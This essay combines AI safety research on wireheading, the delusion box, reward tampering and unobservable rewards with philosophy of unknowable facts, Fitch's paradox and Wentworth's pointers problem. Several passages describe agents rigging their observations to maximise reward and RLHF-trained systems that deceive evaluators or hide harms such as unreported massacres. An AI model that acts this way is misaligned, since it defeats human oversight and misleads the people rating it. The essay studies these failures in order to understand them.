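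Ruth can hope that Paul is well without deciding exactly what she hopes for, but Nadia has to decide because a utility function needs a definite input. Hibbard (2012) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that designers would ideally compute utility from the actual state of the environment. Since they can't, they commonly compute it from the agent's observations. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards. The agent usually receives these rewards as part of its observations, in which case controlling its observations lets it control its reward.

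### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this problem with an imaginary device they called the delusion box. It sits between the agent and its environment and transforms each observation, by a rule the agent chooses, before the agent receives it. At first the rule leaves observations unchanged.

Ring and Orseau based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent with more computing power than any real machine could have. They compared four agents, each built to maximize something different, and assumed that each had explored enough to be almost sure that the box existed.

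| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Yes, to receive the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations early |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
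| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | No, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the agent expects an average of 0.6 without the box. If P is its credence that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × 0.6 + (1 − P) × 1, which assumes full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − 0.6), or about 0.71.

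The goal-seeking agent needs even less confidence to use the box, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the box can produce the required observations in two steps and real success takes five, the agent compares P × 1/4 with 1/32, and uses the box if P is above 1/8.

Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not prove them as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly covers only a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialized. Nadia could not use that function, because her goal is to keep the plants warm, not to have a well-informed robot.

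The word "delusion" is a little misleading for the reinforcement-learning agent, because it need not believe anything false. It can falsify its reward while leaving its other observations intact, and it counts that reward even though it knows it is using the box. Ruth's forged letter worked only because she would forget writing it. Similarly, an agent that scored outcomes by its confidence that the plants were warm would gain nothing from setting a false display if it remembered doing so. Scoring outcomes by observations is therefore different from scoring them by beliefs.

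### Scoring the box with the agent's present model

Hibbard's reply is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then applies the utility function to the states of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the model, and z is one possible sequence of the environment's hidden states. The agent scores each possible sequence and weights the score by the sequence's probability under the model.

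Suppose Nadia's robot estimates a 0.9 probability that the plants will stay warm if it runs the heater and 0.3 if it does not. It has time to either run the heater or set the display to show a warm temperature all night.

| Option | Expected utility, scoring the display | Expected utility, scoring the plants' warmth in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Set the display | 1 | 0.3 |

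A robot that judges outcomes by the temperature display will change the display, while one that judges them by the plants' temperature will run the heater. The second robot never observes the plants' temperature directly, but it leaves the display alone because its current model predicts that the plants would still be cold despite a warm reading. This works only if the robot's history includes its actions. Otherwise it couldn't account for having set the display, and might treat the reading as evidence that the plants are warm.

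In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent earns 1 point whenever it correctly guesses the next value of a switch it can observe directly, and 0 otherwise. The switch keeps its value for four steps, then resets at random. An agent that watches the switch can predict three steps out of four with certainty and has a 0.5 chance of guessing the other correctly, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. An agent that permanently replaces its observations can only guess, and averages 0.5.

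However, this agent needs to see the switch only once per cycle, just after the reset, so it could use the box for the other three steps and still average 0.875. Hibbard similarly notes that an agent gains nothing from further observation once it has an accurate model of a fully predictable environment. His agents avoid the box only when accurate observations are useful to them, just as Ruth had no reason to pay for an honest search if the result would change nothing.

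JGWeissman mentioned the danger that the agent might alter its utility function instead of its observations. Hibbard proves that an agent will not do this if it judges every change by its current utility function, makes only changes that are strict improvements, and runs a program that the environment cannot read or alter. Under these conditions, Nadia's robot would not rewrite its function, because it would predict that a rewritten robot would leave the plants cold.

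### When the model is wrong

Nadia has to write the utility function before the robot has learned its model, so she cannot know which variables the model will contain. Hibbard proposes that designers supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", for the agent to match to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. A wrong match may be worse, because if the robot matched "the warmth of the plants" to the variable that represents the display, it would set the display and score a full point.

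In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepts that his agents need accurate models, but observes that inaccurate ones also cause simpler disasters. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. But an error about the plants' warmth could cause harm without affecting anything else the robot does. The robot might steer around the pots and operate the heater well while scoring the wrong variable, so Nadia would have less warning.

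Another difficulty arises when an agent's model of its environment changes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that is 90 per cent confident that its environment is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model may store this belief as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed utility function based on the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although the environment has not changed. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to prevent improvements to its model. Designers can remove that reason by having the agent plan as if it will always choose its actions with its current model, but they still need a function that interprets the model's beliefs correctly.

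A belief summarizes what the agent has done and observed, so even when interpreted correctly, it cannot contain more information about the task than that history does. If the robot never received any evidence about the plants, nothing would cause its model to track them. The evidence need not be continuous, since a robot that sometimes sees the greenhouse clearly can learn what its temporary false readings conceal.

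Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates his argument with only two small examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids the box. His argument shows that an agent can act on estimates without treating a better-looking estimate as success. That is what Nadia needs, but she still has to get the robot to learn the right thing.

### Rewards the agent never perceives

Sometimes the agent can learn about its reward only through a costly test, or cannot learn about it when it acts. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually doesn't see the result when it happens, and may never see it.

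One way to treat such a case as ordinary reinforcement learning is to replace the unseen reward with the agent's expectation of it. This leaves the expected utility of every plan unchanged, for the same reason that honest evidence could not change Ruth's expected credence. But it can hide how much the agent loses through ignorance. Researchers measure that loss by regret, the difference between what an agent can expect to get and what it would get if it knew its environment from the start.

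In a version of Kosoy's example, an agent has two buttons. It begins in a state worth 0.5, and in every later round one button leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The states look identical, and the agent gives each button a 0.5 chance of being the good one. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the agent's expected total is:

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5

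An agent that knew the right button would get 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. If we scored the informed agent by the ignorant agent's expectations, it would also get 5, and the regret would appear to be zero. Regret therefore has to be measured with the actual rewards, even though the agent never observes them.

No agent can learn the right button here, because no observation distinguishes the two states. Kosoy therefore attaches rewards only to differences that could show up in some observation. She proves that for every suitable reward function of this kind, some experiment is certain to end and gives the right answer on average. The answer describes the environment as it was when the experiment began, because the experiment may change the environment.

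Kosoy illustrates this with a machine that wants there to be paperclips inside a closed box. It can pull levers to shape scrap metal in the box and open a shutter to look in. But opening the shutter makes the tools inside move wildly and ruins whatever they have made. The machine has to look occasionally to learn which levers work, and then leave the shutter closed. It has paperclips mostly when it can't see them. A machine that valued the sight of paperclips would instead keep opening the shutter.

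Her main theorem gives a guarantee for an agent that learns in this way. As the agent becomes more patient, giving distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones, its average regret per round approaches zero. The limit on the regret shrinks roughly with the cube root of 1 − γ, where γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. The theorem requires several assumptions:

- The agent can always see which state it is in, but only as a label whose meaning it has to learn. Kosoy compares a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see the colours but must find out which metal is heavier.
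- The experiment that estimates the reward has a limited expected length.
- No mistake is irreversible.
- The agent starts with a suitable set of hypotheses, and the guarantee averages over them according to its initial credences.

These conditions exclude many human concerns. Alice cannot see the state of the person she hopes to save, and a death from malaria is irreversible. Kosoy also discusses a bodyguard robot that could save someone by blocking a bullet with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, her framework must give the same reward whether or not the person survives. Irene's wish for a book that would appear after her death raises the same difficulty. Kosoy notes that a designer could easily handle these cases by allowing rewards that nobody can observe, but would then lose the guarantee that the agent can learn.

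Learning is also hard when the agent loses points by checking its reward. In an example that accompanies Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling's *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect coins but sees what they are worth only after pushing a button that makes it lose points. The rewards count whether or not the agent sees them, so the best policy is to ignore the button and take the large coin. But the agent has to push the button to discover this. Many learning methods rely on optimism, trying whatever might turn out well. Parisi and colleagues argue that these methods can lead to poor behaviour here because the agent doesn't take the steps that would reduce its uncertainty.

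### Massacres that go unreported

When a system learns its goals from people's judgements, what those people observe matters as well as what the system observes. In Wentworth's example from *The Pointers Problem*, people rank possible worlds from pictures, and the system learns to prefer atrocities that do not reach the news. Suppose a person doing the ranking values a world without a massacre at 100 and a world with one at 0, and is 98 per cent confident that there was no massacre if the pictures show no sign of one.

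| World | Actual score | The person's score from the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No massacre | 100 | 98 |
| A massacre that the news does not report | 0 | 98 |
| A massacre that the news reports | 0 | 0 |

A system that learns to maximize the scores in the right-hand column has no reason to prefer the first world to the second. It would gain 98 points by keeping a massacre out of the news, and no more than that by preventing it. This can happen even if the person is neither callous nor dishonest and nobody tampers with the pictures.

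Wentworth objects to asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures, which is meant to let them consider everything an action would do. The objection is that people can't work out all the consequences, that their understanding of the world may be inaccurate, and that some actions may involve things they have no concept of. For example, someone who lived before modern science could hardly have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

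Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a general version of the problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce what they prefer. If people see only part of what happens, the training can favour behaviour that looks best to them over behaviour that is best. The system may then increase how much they overestimate its work, do worse work to make a good impression, or both. The theorem concerns an idealized learner with unlimited data, but Lang and colleagues also cite two experimental papers from 2024, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can arise when evaluators have partial information or little time. Such experiments can show that a model satisfies a grader without doing the task, but not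 that it values the grader's approval, since it may only have learned habits that tend to earn approval.

Designers could try to correct the ratings for what people could not see. Lang and colleagues find that if the system knows how people form beliefs from their observations, their choices sometimes fully reveal what they value. In other cases, several sets of values fit the same choices, and even unlimited feedback would not show which is right. In the table, the person gives the first two worlds the same score, so the system cannot learn from these ratings alone that she would much prefer the first.

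### Whether people resemble these agents

Nadia's robot can act only on its estimates, yet it runs the heater and leaves the display alone. So the fact that people can act only on their beliefs doesn't mean they must care only about their beliefs. But Nadia could just as easily have built the robot that sets the display. Both designs are coherent, so we need other evidence to find out which one people resemble, if either.

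Hibbard thinks people resemble his agents, and gives his own motives as an example. While writing, he cannot see or hear his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He says their happiness is one of his motives, and that he would avoid delusions that kept him from knowing how they were. He can watch a film without being misled, because it changes his picture of a make-believe world and not of the real one.

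He gives the same explanation for avoiding methamphetamine addiction. He predicts that it would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, which he values now. This example is weaker because addiction usually brings illness and misery, so someone who cared only about his own future experiences would also have good reason to avoid it.

The dogs are a better case, but wanting to know how they are is different from wanting them to be well. We could separate the two by asking Hibbard to choose between happy dogs that he would always believe were miserable and miserable dogs that he would always believe were happy. If he chose the happy dogs, he would be accepting a false belief, and the distress it would cause him, for the dogs' sake.

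## A fact that no evidence could settle

Shelly Kagan imagined someone who loves prime numbers and hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. Tessa, as we can call her, will never find out, because nobody can count the atoms, whereas Hibbard can check on his dogs by walking into the kitchen. Kagan thought it absurd that a prime total would benefit her. In his story, as *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* retells it, the number is in fact prime, so he did not doubt that her desire could be satisfied.

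Clara has a less eccentric wish. She hopes that her great-grandfather Thomas was not afraid when he drowned in 1911. His fishing boat sank at night, and no one who saw his face that night survived.

### Four ways of never finding out

Yu mentions several wishes and gives a different reason why people cannot know whether each is satisfied. We understand the universe too poorly to know about its atoms, nobody recorded Napoleon's favourite colour, and we cannot know whether people will flourish centuries from now. But the people alive then will presumably know how they are doing, so only those who live earlier cannot learn that outcome. The table sorts such cases by who could learn the answer. The pottery example comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson.

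| Who could learn the outcome | Example | Is there a fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Other people, but not the person with the wish | Whether people flourish centuries from now | Yes |
| Anyone who looked, but nobody ever does | Whether a piece of Roman pottery lies in a field where nobody digs | Yes |
| Nobody | How many atoms there are, or what Thomas felt | Yes, unless truth depends on evidence |
| Nobody, because there is nothing to learn | Which colour Napoleon liked best, if it varied with his mood | No |

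Thomas knew whether he was afraid, so his feelings are unknowable only to people who came later, whereas no one could ever have known the number of atoms.

The fact itself is missing only when there is nothing to learn. Philosophers disagree about whether there can be a fact that nobody could ever learn, because they disagree about what truth is.

### Truth that does not wait for evidence

A realist about some subject holds that statements about it are true or false whether or not anyone could ever get evidence for them. For a realist about the past, what Thomas felt in 1911 determines whether Clara has what she wants, and would do so even if nobody had ever wondered what he felt.

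Realists can say the same about utility. Suppose Tessa's utility is 100 if the number of atoms in the observable universe is prime and 0 if it isn't. There are very roughly 10⁸⁰ of these atoms. Among whole numbers close to a large number N, the fraction that are prime is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, which is about 184 when N is 10⁸⁰. With nothing else to go on, her credence that the total is prime should therefore be about 1/184, which makes her expected utility 100/184, or about 0.54. On the realist view, her actual utility is either 100 or 0, even though nobody ever learns which.

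The British philosopher Michael Dummett questioned this picture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains that he saw a series of separate debates about realism, so someone could be an anti-realist about arithmetic and a realist about the past. Tessa's wish involves arithmetic as well as physics, but any doubt has to be about the count. A long enough calculation would show whether any given number is prime, so even an anti-realist about arithmetic can accept that it either is or isn't.

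### A man who never faced danger

In "Truth" (1959), Dummett discusses the claim that Jones, a man who died without ever facing danger, was brave. The claim seems to mean that Jones would have acted bravely if he had been in danger. If nothing we could discover about him bears on what he would have done, it is hard to see what could make the claim true or false.

A realist might answer that something in Jones, such as his character or the state of his brain, determined whether he would have stood firm or run away, even if no one could detect it. An anti-realist replies that we understand a statement by knowing what would count as evidence for it, so where no evidence is possible, we have no right to assume that the statement is either true or false.

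*A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, which discusses a later essay by Dummett, describes how a behaviourist would treat such a case. For the behaviourist, being brave means reacting bravely in danger, and not being brave means reacting like a coward. So if someone dies without ever being in danger, it was neither true nor false that they were brave. But many people think brave behaviour results from a brave character. If they are right, someone can have that character without ever having occasion to show it.

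Suppose Clara also hopes that Thomas's brother Edwin, a clerk who never faced danger, was brave. A realist will say that her wish is either satisfied or unsatisfied, although nobody can tell which. The behaviourist will say it is neither.

Dummett's anti-realist is more careful than the behaviourist. *Unshadowed Anti-Realism* explains that he rejects bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, yet accepts that no statement is neither true nor false. He can't say that Clara's wish is neither satisfied nor unsatisfied, because that would mean both that Edwin was not brave and that it is not the case that he was not brave, which is a contradiction. But he also has no grounds for calling the wish satisfied, for calling it unsatisfied, or for insisting that it must be one or the other.

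Someone who doubts that there is a fact about Edwin's courage need not doubt that there is one about Thomas's fear. Whether Edwin was brave depends on what he would have done in a situation that never arose, whereas Thomas was in the water and felt something there. An anti-realist about the past could still refuse to say that Thomas was either afraid or not, because no trace of his feelings remains. That is much harder to believe, since whether a man was terrified does not seem to depend on whether anyone who could describe it got home.

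### If every truth could be known

The logician Frederic Fitch published an argument in 1963 that makes trouble for anyone who thinks that truth never outruns what people could find out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), he got it from an anonymous referee in 1945, who turned out sixty years later to have been Alonzo Church. In the argument, "nobody ever knows" means that no person knows at any time:

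1. Suppose that for every truth, it is possible for somebody to know it.
2. Suppose also that there is a truth, p, that nobody ever knows.
3. Then the longer statement "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is true as well.
4. By step 1, it is possible for somebody to know this longer statement.
5. Anyone who knew it would know both parts. They would know p, and they would know that nobody ever knows p.
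6. People can know only what is true, so it would be true that nobody ever knows p.
7. Somebody would then know p although nobody ever does. This is a contradiction, so it is impossible for anyone to know the longer statement.
8. Steps 4 and 7 conflict, so steps 1 and 2 cannot both be right. If it is possible to know every truth, then there is no truth that nobody ever knows.

Hardly anyone can accept that conclusion. It implies, for example, that somebody at some time knows exactly how many hairs Thomas had on his head when he died. The obvious response is to reject step 1. Williamson thinks the argument is a problem for certain theories of truth, not for common sense.

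Fitch was working on a theory of value. He wanted to say, roughly, that something is valuable to a person if there is some truth such that, if she knew it, she would desire the thing. Many desire theorists say something similar when they count only the desires of a well-informed person. But suppose nobody could possibly know the truth in question. Logicians usually treat "if she knew it, she would desire the thing" as true when the "if" part is impossible, whatever the thing is. A single unknowable truth would then make everything valuable to everyone. Fitch avoided this result by counting only truths that a person could know.

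### Good that nobody ever knows of

Some wishes have the same form as Fitch's longer statement. Victor wants to do good that nobody, including him, ever knows about. He hides some banknotes in the pocket of an old coat and leaves it outside a charity shop. A woman buys the coat, finds the money and spends it on medicine that saves her daughter's life. She assumes the notes were lost by accident, and nobody ever learns that Victor's gift saved the girl.

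Victor has what he wanted, but nobody could ever have known that he had it. If he had traced the coat and learned about the daughter, he would have known about the good he did, and his wish would have failed. Better instruments or records could not help, because the obstacle is logical. Tessa's case is different because her wish does not rule out somebody counting the atoms.

The exact wording of such a wish matters. If Victor only wanted nobody else to know, he could follow the coat home and be satisfied. Even with his original wish, he can be fairly confident that it will come true without knowing that it will. If he thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the money will do good, and a 0.9 chance that, if it does, nobody will ever know, his credence in getting his wish is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that similar arguments work for rational belief, so a donor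 who wanted to do good that nobody ever had reason to believe he had done would face the same difficulty.

If a satisfied desire adds to people's well-being only when they are aware that it is satisfied, Victor's wish can never add to his, even if it comes true. Yu suggests that people usually want to know whether their desires are satisfied, but this doesn't help, because if Victor also wanted to know, he could never satisfy both desires.

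Anti-realists have answered Fitch in several ways, with different consequences for Victor. Some adopt intuitionistic logic, in which showing that a statement cannot be false is not enough to show that it is true. They accept that there is no truth that nobody ever knows, but refuse to infer that somebody knows each truth. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but they have to say that Victor's wish could not be satisfied, and that if nobody ever knows that his money did good, then it did none. Philip Percival and Williamson have raised this kind of objection for ordinary facts about the world, though David DeVidi and Graham Solomon think that someone who ties truth to knowledge should accept the result. That result seems hard to accept, because the medicine would work just as well whether or not anyone traced the money.

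Neil Tennant instead exempts statements that nobody could know without contradiction. Victor's wish can then be satisfied even though nobody could know that it was. Dorothy Edgington keeps a link with knowledge by allowing that someone in a merely possible situation could know what is true in the actual one. On her view, somebody who doesn't exist but might have existed could know that Victor did good and that nobody in the actual world ever found out. Williamson objects that nothing connects such a person to our situation, so it is unclear how they could think about it in particular.

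Tennant's answer also limits what realists can conclude from Fitch's argument. At best, Fitch shows that some truths are unknowable because of their logical form, not that any truths about atoms or dead sailors are unknowable because of their subject matter. So Victor's case is a good reason to reject the claim that every truth could be known, but it doesn't help answer the question of Edwin's courage.

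### When no choice could reveal the value

Even if there is a fact about the atoms, someone might doubt that Tessa values a prime total. Economists often identify what people value with what they would choose, and she can't predict how any of her choices would affect the number of atoms. If no choice could show that she values a prime total, then the value explains none of her choices, and we may as well leave it out of our description of her.

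The number of atoms adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option, so it never changes which option is best. The same is true of the happiness of people whom a decision does not affect. If tea is worth 6 to Tessa and coffee is worth 4, tea is still the better choice however much the number of atoms adds to both.

| Her attitude to a prime total | Expected utility of tea | Expected utility of coffee |
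|---|---|---|
| She wants it (100 if prime) | 6.54 | 4.54 |
| She is indifferent | 6 | 4 |
| She dreads it (−100 if prime) | 5.46 | 3.46 |

She drinks tea in every row, and always by a margin of 2. The same holds for all her other choices.

Wentworth's concern for a random person in Mumbai makes no difference to his choices either. "And yet, I do value it," he writes in *The Pointers Problem* about the happiness of people he will never meet. The problem would arise even for a perfect reasoner who always maximized expected utility, so it isn't a result of people being confused or inconsistent.

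The objection assumes that valuing something is only a matter of what a person does. Yu counts someone as desiring a thing if they are disposed either to act for it or to feel enthusiasm or attraction when they think about it. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, or being disposed to try to get it, from wanting it in a more robust sense, or being genuinely attracted to it. Tessa could want a prime total in the robust sense. Her delight at the thought is evidence that she does, though it might only show that she enjoys thinking about large primes.

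There is better evidence that people care about strangers they will never affect. If a woman has often helped strangers she could reach, including some she never heard from again, the simplest account is that she cares about strangers. We could instead say that she cares about all of them except those she will never affect, but nothing in her behaviour supports that exception, and we would have to revise the account whenever she became able to affect someone we had excluded. Tessa's wish has no such support from her behaviour, because she has never done anything to make a total prime.

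### Choices with an imaginary lever

Another reply is to ask what people would choose if they could affect the outcome. Suppose Tessa had a lever that would add a few atoms to the universe and make the total prime. If she would pay to pull it, she seems to value a prime total after all.

As with Ruth's forged letter, the choice has to separate the fact from the belief, so we can offer Tessa two levers. One makes the total prime but leaves her convinced that it isn't, and the other leaves the total unchanged but convinces her that it is prime. If she would pull the first, she wants more than a pleasant belief about atoms. Clara's lever would have to change the past, so we can instead ask her whether she would rather that Thomas had been calm and she had always believed he was terrified, or that he had been terrified and she had always believed he was calm.

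Nobody will ever make these offers, so the reply relies on facts about what Tessa and Clara would do in situations that never arise. Dummett's doubts about Jones concerned facts of this kind. Anyone who thinks that nothing settles whether Jones would have been brave should also doubt that anything settles whether Tessa would have pulled the lever. The reply works for realists about untested dispositions, who can say that Tessa has an attitude now that would show itself at the lever, just as Jones had a character that would have shown itself in danger. It is of little use against a behaviourist.

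Having the lever might also change what a person wants. Someone able to rearrange the universe's atoms could use them to cure diseases, and might lose interest in prime numbers. We would then learn from her choice what a very powerful person wants, not what Tessa wants today. Philosophers call this kind of mistake a conditional fallacy, and Fitch was trying to avoid a version of it in his theory of value. Victor's wish is an extreme example. If he had a lever that he knew would save a child, pulling it would let him know he had done good, so he would have a reason to leave it alone. He would seem not to want something he wants very much. We could test him only with a lever that might not work.

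Tessa's hypothetical choices may also depend on when and how she is asked. She might pay ten dollars for a prime total if someone asked her after a lecture on number theory, and nothing if she was thinking about her rent. In both cases she has the lever and understands what it does. We could require that she be calm and have thought carefully, but careful thought might lead her to different answers depending on which considerations came up first. If all reasonable ways of asking would get the same answer, that answer is a good guide to what she values. They probably would if the question were whether to help a stranger at no loss to herself. If the answers vary, there may be no fact about how much Tessa values a prime total, or even about whether she does.

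### What the world leaves open and what the person leaves open

A missing fact about a person's preferences is different from a missing fact about the world. Suppose historians discover that Thomas was too drunk on rum to understand what was happening when the boat went down. Clara now knows everything she could ask about him, but she may still not know whether she got her wish. She hoped that he was not afraid, but she may have pictured him facing death calmly. If she never specifically wished for either calm or the mere absence of fear, no further fact about Thomas can settle whether her wish came true.

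The table separates the two kinds of gap. It classifies Edwin's case as a behaviourist would, whereas a realist would say that there is a fact about whether he was brave.

| | The world settles the matter | The world does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **The wish is definite** | Clara wants Thomas not to have felt fear, and there is a fact about what he felt | Clara wants Edwin to have been someone who would act bravely in danger, but nothing settles what he would have done |
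| **The wish is not definite** | Thomas was drunk and felt no fear, but Clara never decided whether that would do | Clara never decided what kind of courage she meant, and nothing settles what Edwin would have done |

Tessa's wish is less definite than it looks. Atoms constantly lose and regain electrons, so she would need to say whether a stripped nucleus still counts as an atom. She would also need to name a moment, because nuclear reactions in stars keep changing the total. According to relativity, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which distant events happen at the same moment. If she means the whole universe and it is infinite, there may be no such number. These details would hardly matter if she only wanted there to be a great many atoms, but adding a single atom to a large prime total makes it even, and so no longer prime.

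An indefinite wish can still have a definite answer if every reasonable way of making it precise gives the same result. If there are only two ways of counting, each total has a 1/184 chance of being prime, and we treat the totals as unrelated, then neither total would be prime about 98.9 per cent of the time. In those cases Tessa's wish would be frustrated however she meant it. But with a thousand ways of counting, the chance that none of the totals is prime falls to about 0.4 per cent, and the chance that all of them are is practically zero. The answer would almost certainly depend on the way of counting, and unless Tessa preferred one, there would be no fact about whether she had got what she wanted. A realist can accept this, because each way of counting still has a true answer even if nothing about Tessa determines which one matters.

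She could choose a way of counting today, which would give her a definite wish but would not show that she had wanted exactly that all along. Clara can likewise decide whether a drunken man's lack of fear is good enough. But if she decides that Thomas must have been sober and calm, her decision does not determine whether he was.

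## Concern for ghosts that do not exist

Clara's wish is about a man who once lived, and Tessa's is about atoms that exist. Agnes believes the ghosts of her grandparents live in the family house. She wants them to be content, so she lights a candle for them every evening. If there are no ghosts, her wish is about things that don't exist, which is a different difficulty from being unable to find out what Thomas felt.

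In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth uses ghosts to show a conflict between two claims that both seem true. People care about how the world is, not about their estimate of it, but they also care about it in terms of their own picture of the world. They valued friends and trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and hardly anyone thinks about those fields now. The things people value must therefore be objects in their world-models rather than a complete list of physical facts, and some of those objects, such as ghosts, may not exist.

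People's concepts seem to them to point to things outside their heads. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, each concept points to, and what it means for the concept to correspond to that thing.

### The charge of a type error

Wentworth concludes that it is a type error to talk about someone's values "actually being satisfied". Programmers use this term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object, such as trying to take the square root of a word. His reasoning is roughly this:

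1. A person's utility function takes objects in her world-model as its inputs.
2. The world itself does not consist of objects in her model.
3. So nobody can apply her utility function directly to the world.

This is correct, but a translation can avoid the problem. A walker can ask whether there is really a spring in square B4 of her map, even though the square is not itself a piece of ground, because she knows which piece of ground it stands for. Suppose the rule g converts the state of the world, w, into the matching state of a person's model. Her actual utility is then u(g(w)), which contains no type error.

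This works only if there is a suitable rule g, and for many concepts there seems to be one, at least roughly. Wentworth thinks that "tree" corresponds to a pattern found in many places on Earth. Even an alien with a very different world-model could recognize the pattern and realize that it could learn about other trees by examining one. He thinks that ghosts and perpetual motion machines probably have no referent. So his charge holds for Agnes's wish but not for Ruth's hope that Paul is well, provided that "well" corresponds closely enough to something about Paul.

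A person may not know which kind of value she has. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes Neptune as a latent variable for most scientists, but one that Johann Galle could observe once he had his telescope. Urbain Le Verrier had predicted Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He later used irregularities in Mercury's orbit to infer another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. An astronomer who hoped in 1845 that the unseen planet beyond Uranus had a moon would have got his wish, while one who hoped in 1860 that Vulcan had a moon had reasoned in much the same way, but there was no planet for his hope to be about.

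### If there are no ghosts

If there are no ghosts, there may be nothing to satisfy and nothing to worry about, depending on exactly what Agnes wants.

| What Agnes wants | Result if there are no ghosts |
|---|---|
| That any ghosts there are should be content | Satisfied, because no ghost is discontented |
| That there should be contented ghosts | Frustrated |
| That her grandmother's ghost should be content | Frustrated, or neither satisfied nor frustrated |

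The last row is uncertain because philosophers disagree about whether statements about things that do not exist are false or neither true nor false. The reply works best for the first row. In the second row, Agnes did not get something she wanted, although nobody could have given it to her.

She still cares about how the world is, and not only about her own beliefs, even though the ghosts she is concerned for do not exist. As with Irene and her book, a hypnotist could make her confident but could not give her what she wants.

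Learning the truth need not change Agnes's values either. Someone who learns that her favourite café closed years ago is disappointed, but she still likes cafés of that kind. Agnes might likewise still want ghosts to be content if there were any. Most of what she cares about, such as her children's health, has nothing to do with ghosts.

### When a whole morality depends on ghosts

In 2021, the AI researcher Abram Demski gave a stronger version of the example, in which a woman, like almost everyone she knows, tries to keep her ancestors' ghosts happy. This aim is central to her morality and helps to justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives. If Agnes is like this, learning that the ghosts do not exist is worse than finding a café closed, because they were her reason for valuing other things.

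Demski realized that someone could still reply that Agnes's beliefs may already determine how she would respond to the news. Perhaps she would go on being honest for the sake of the living. Anyone who understood her well enough could work this out and help her accordingly.

He therefore added that Agnes does not trust her own reaction. She expects that the news would leave her confused about what to believe and what to do with herself. She would eventually settle on some way to live, but she has no confidence now that it would be a good one. She would want to think very carefully about it, or to know what she would decide if she were wiser.

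To help Agnes, then, an observer would need to know which ways of making the decision she respects, as well as what she would do. The observer might be 90 per cent sure that she would stop feeling bound by promises to the dead and sell the house she had promised her grandmother to keep. Agnes could agree with the prediction and still regard the sale as a lapse, like something she would do when drunk. She might trust a year of reflection, or the advice of people she admires, and these could lead to different answers.

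Perhaps few people are like this. Most people have several reasons to be honest, and someone who loses a religious faith can go on loving her family. But that would not fully reassure a devout believer, who might not trust her later self, after losing her faith, to judge what she had really valued.

### One word for several causes

Demski's other example, depression, involves no belief in the supernatural. People often talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes symptoms such as poor sleep, tiredness and low mood. Demski says many psychologists instead think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Someone who sleeps badly may be too tired to see friends, become lonely, and then lie awake worrying.

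A model that explains five symptoms by one hidden cause is simpler than a model that connects every pair of symptoms, because it needs only five links instead of ten. But anyone who takes the hidden cause literally believes in an extra fact, which could in principle vary even if all five symptoms stayed the same.

Demski asks us to imagine that people can understand depression only as a single thing and want to be rid of it. A machine meant to help them models all the interacting causes but has no concept of depression. It should not try to convince people that their depression has been cured. It also should not simply replace its own model with theirs, because it would lose the knowledge that could make it more effective.

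The machine could look for the best translation of "depression" into its own model, an approach that Demski attributes to Wentworth. However, several translations may fit equally well while the symptoms rise and fall together, but give different results once treatment stops the symptoms from changing together. The table scores the severity of three problems from 0 to 10.

| | Sleep | Mood | Isolation | Average | Worst problem |
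|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After treatment A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| After treatment B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Treatment A is better if "depression" means the average, and treatment B is better if it means the worst problem. Past cases in which all three scores were equal could not show which translation was right.

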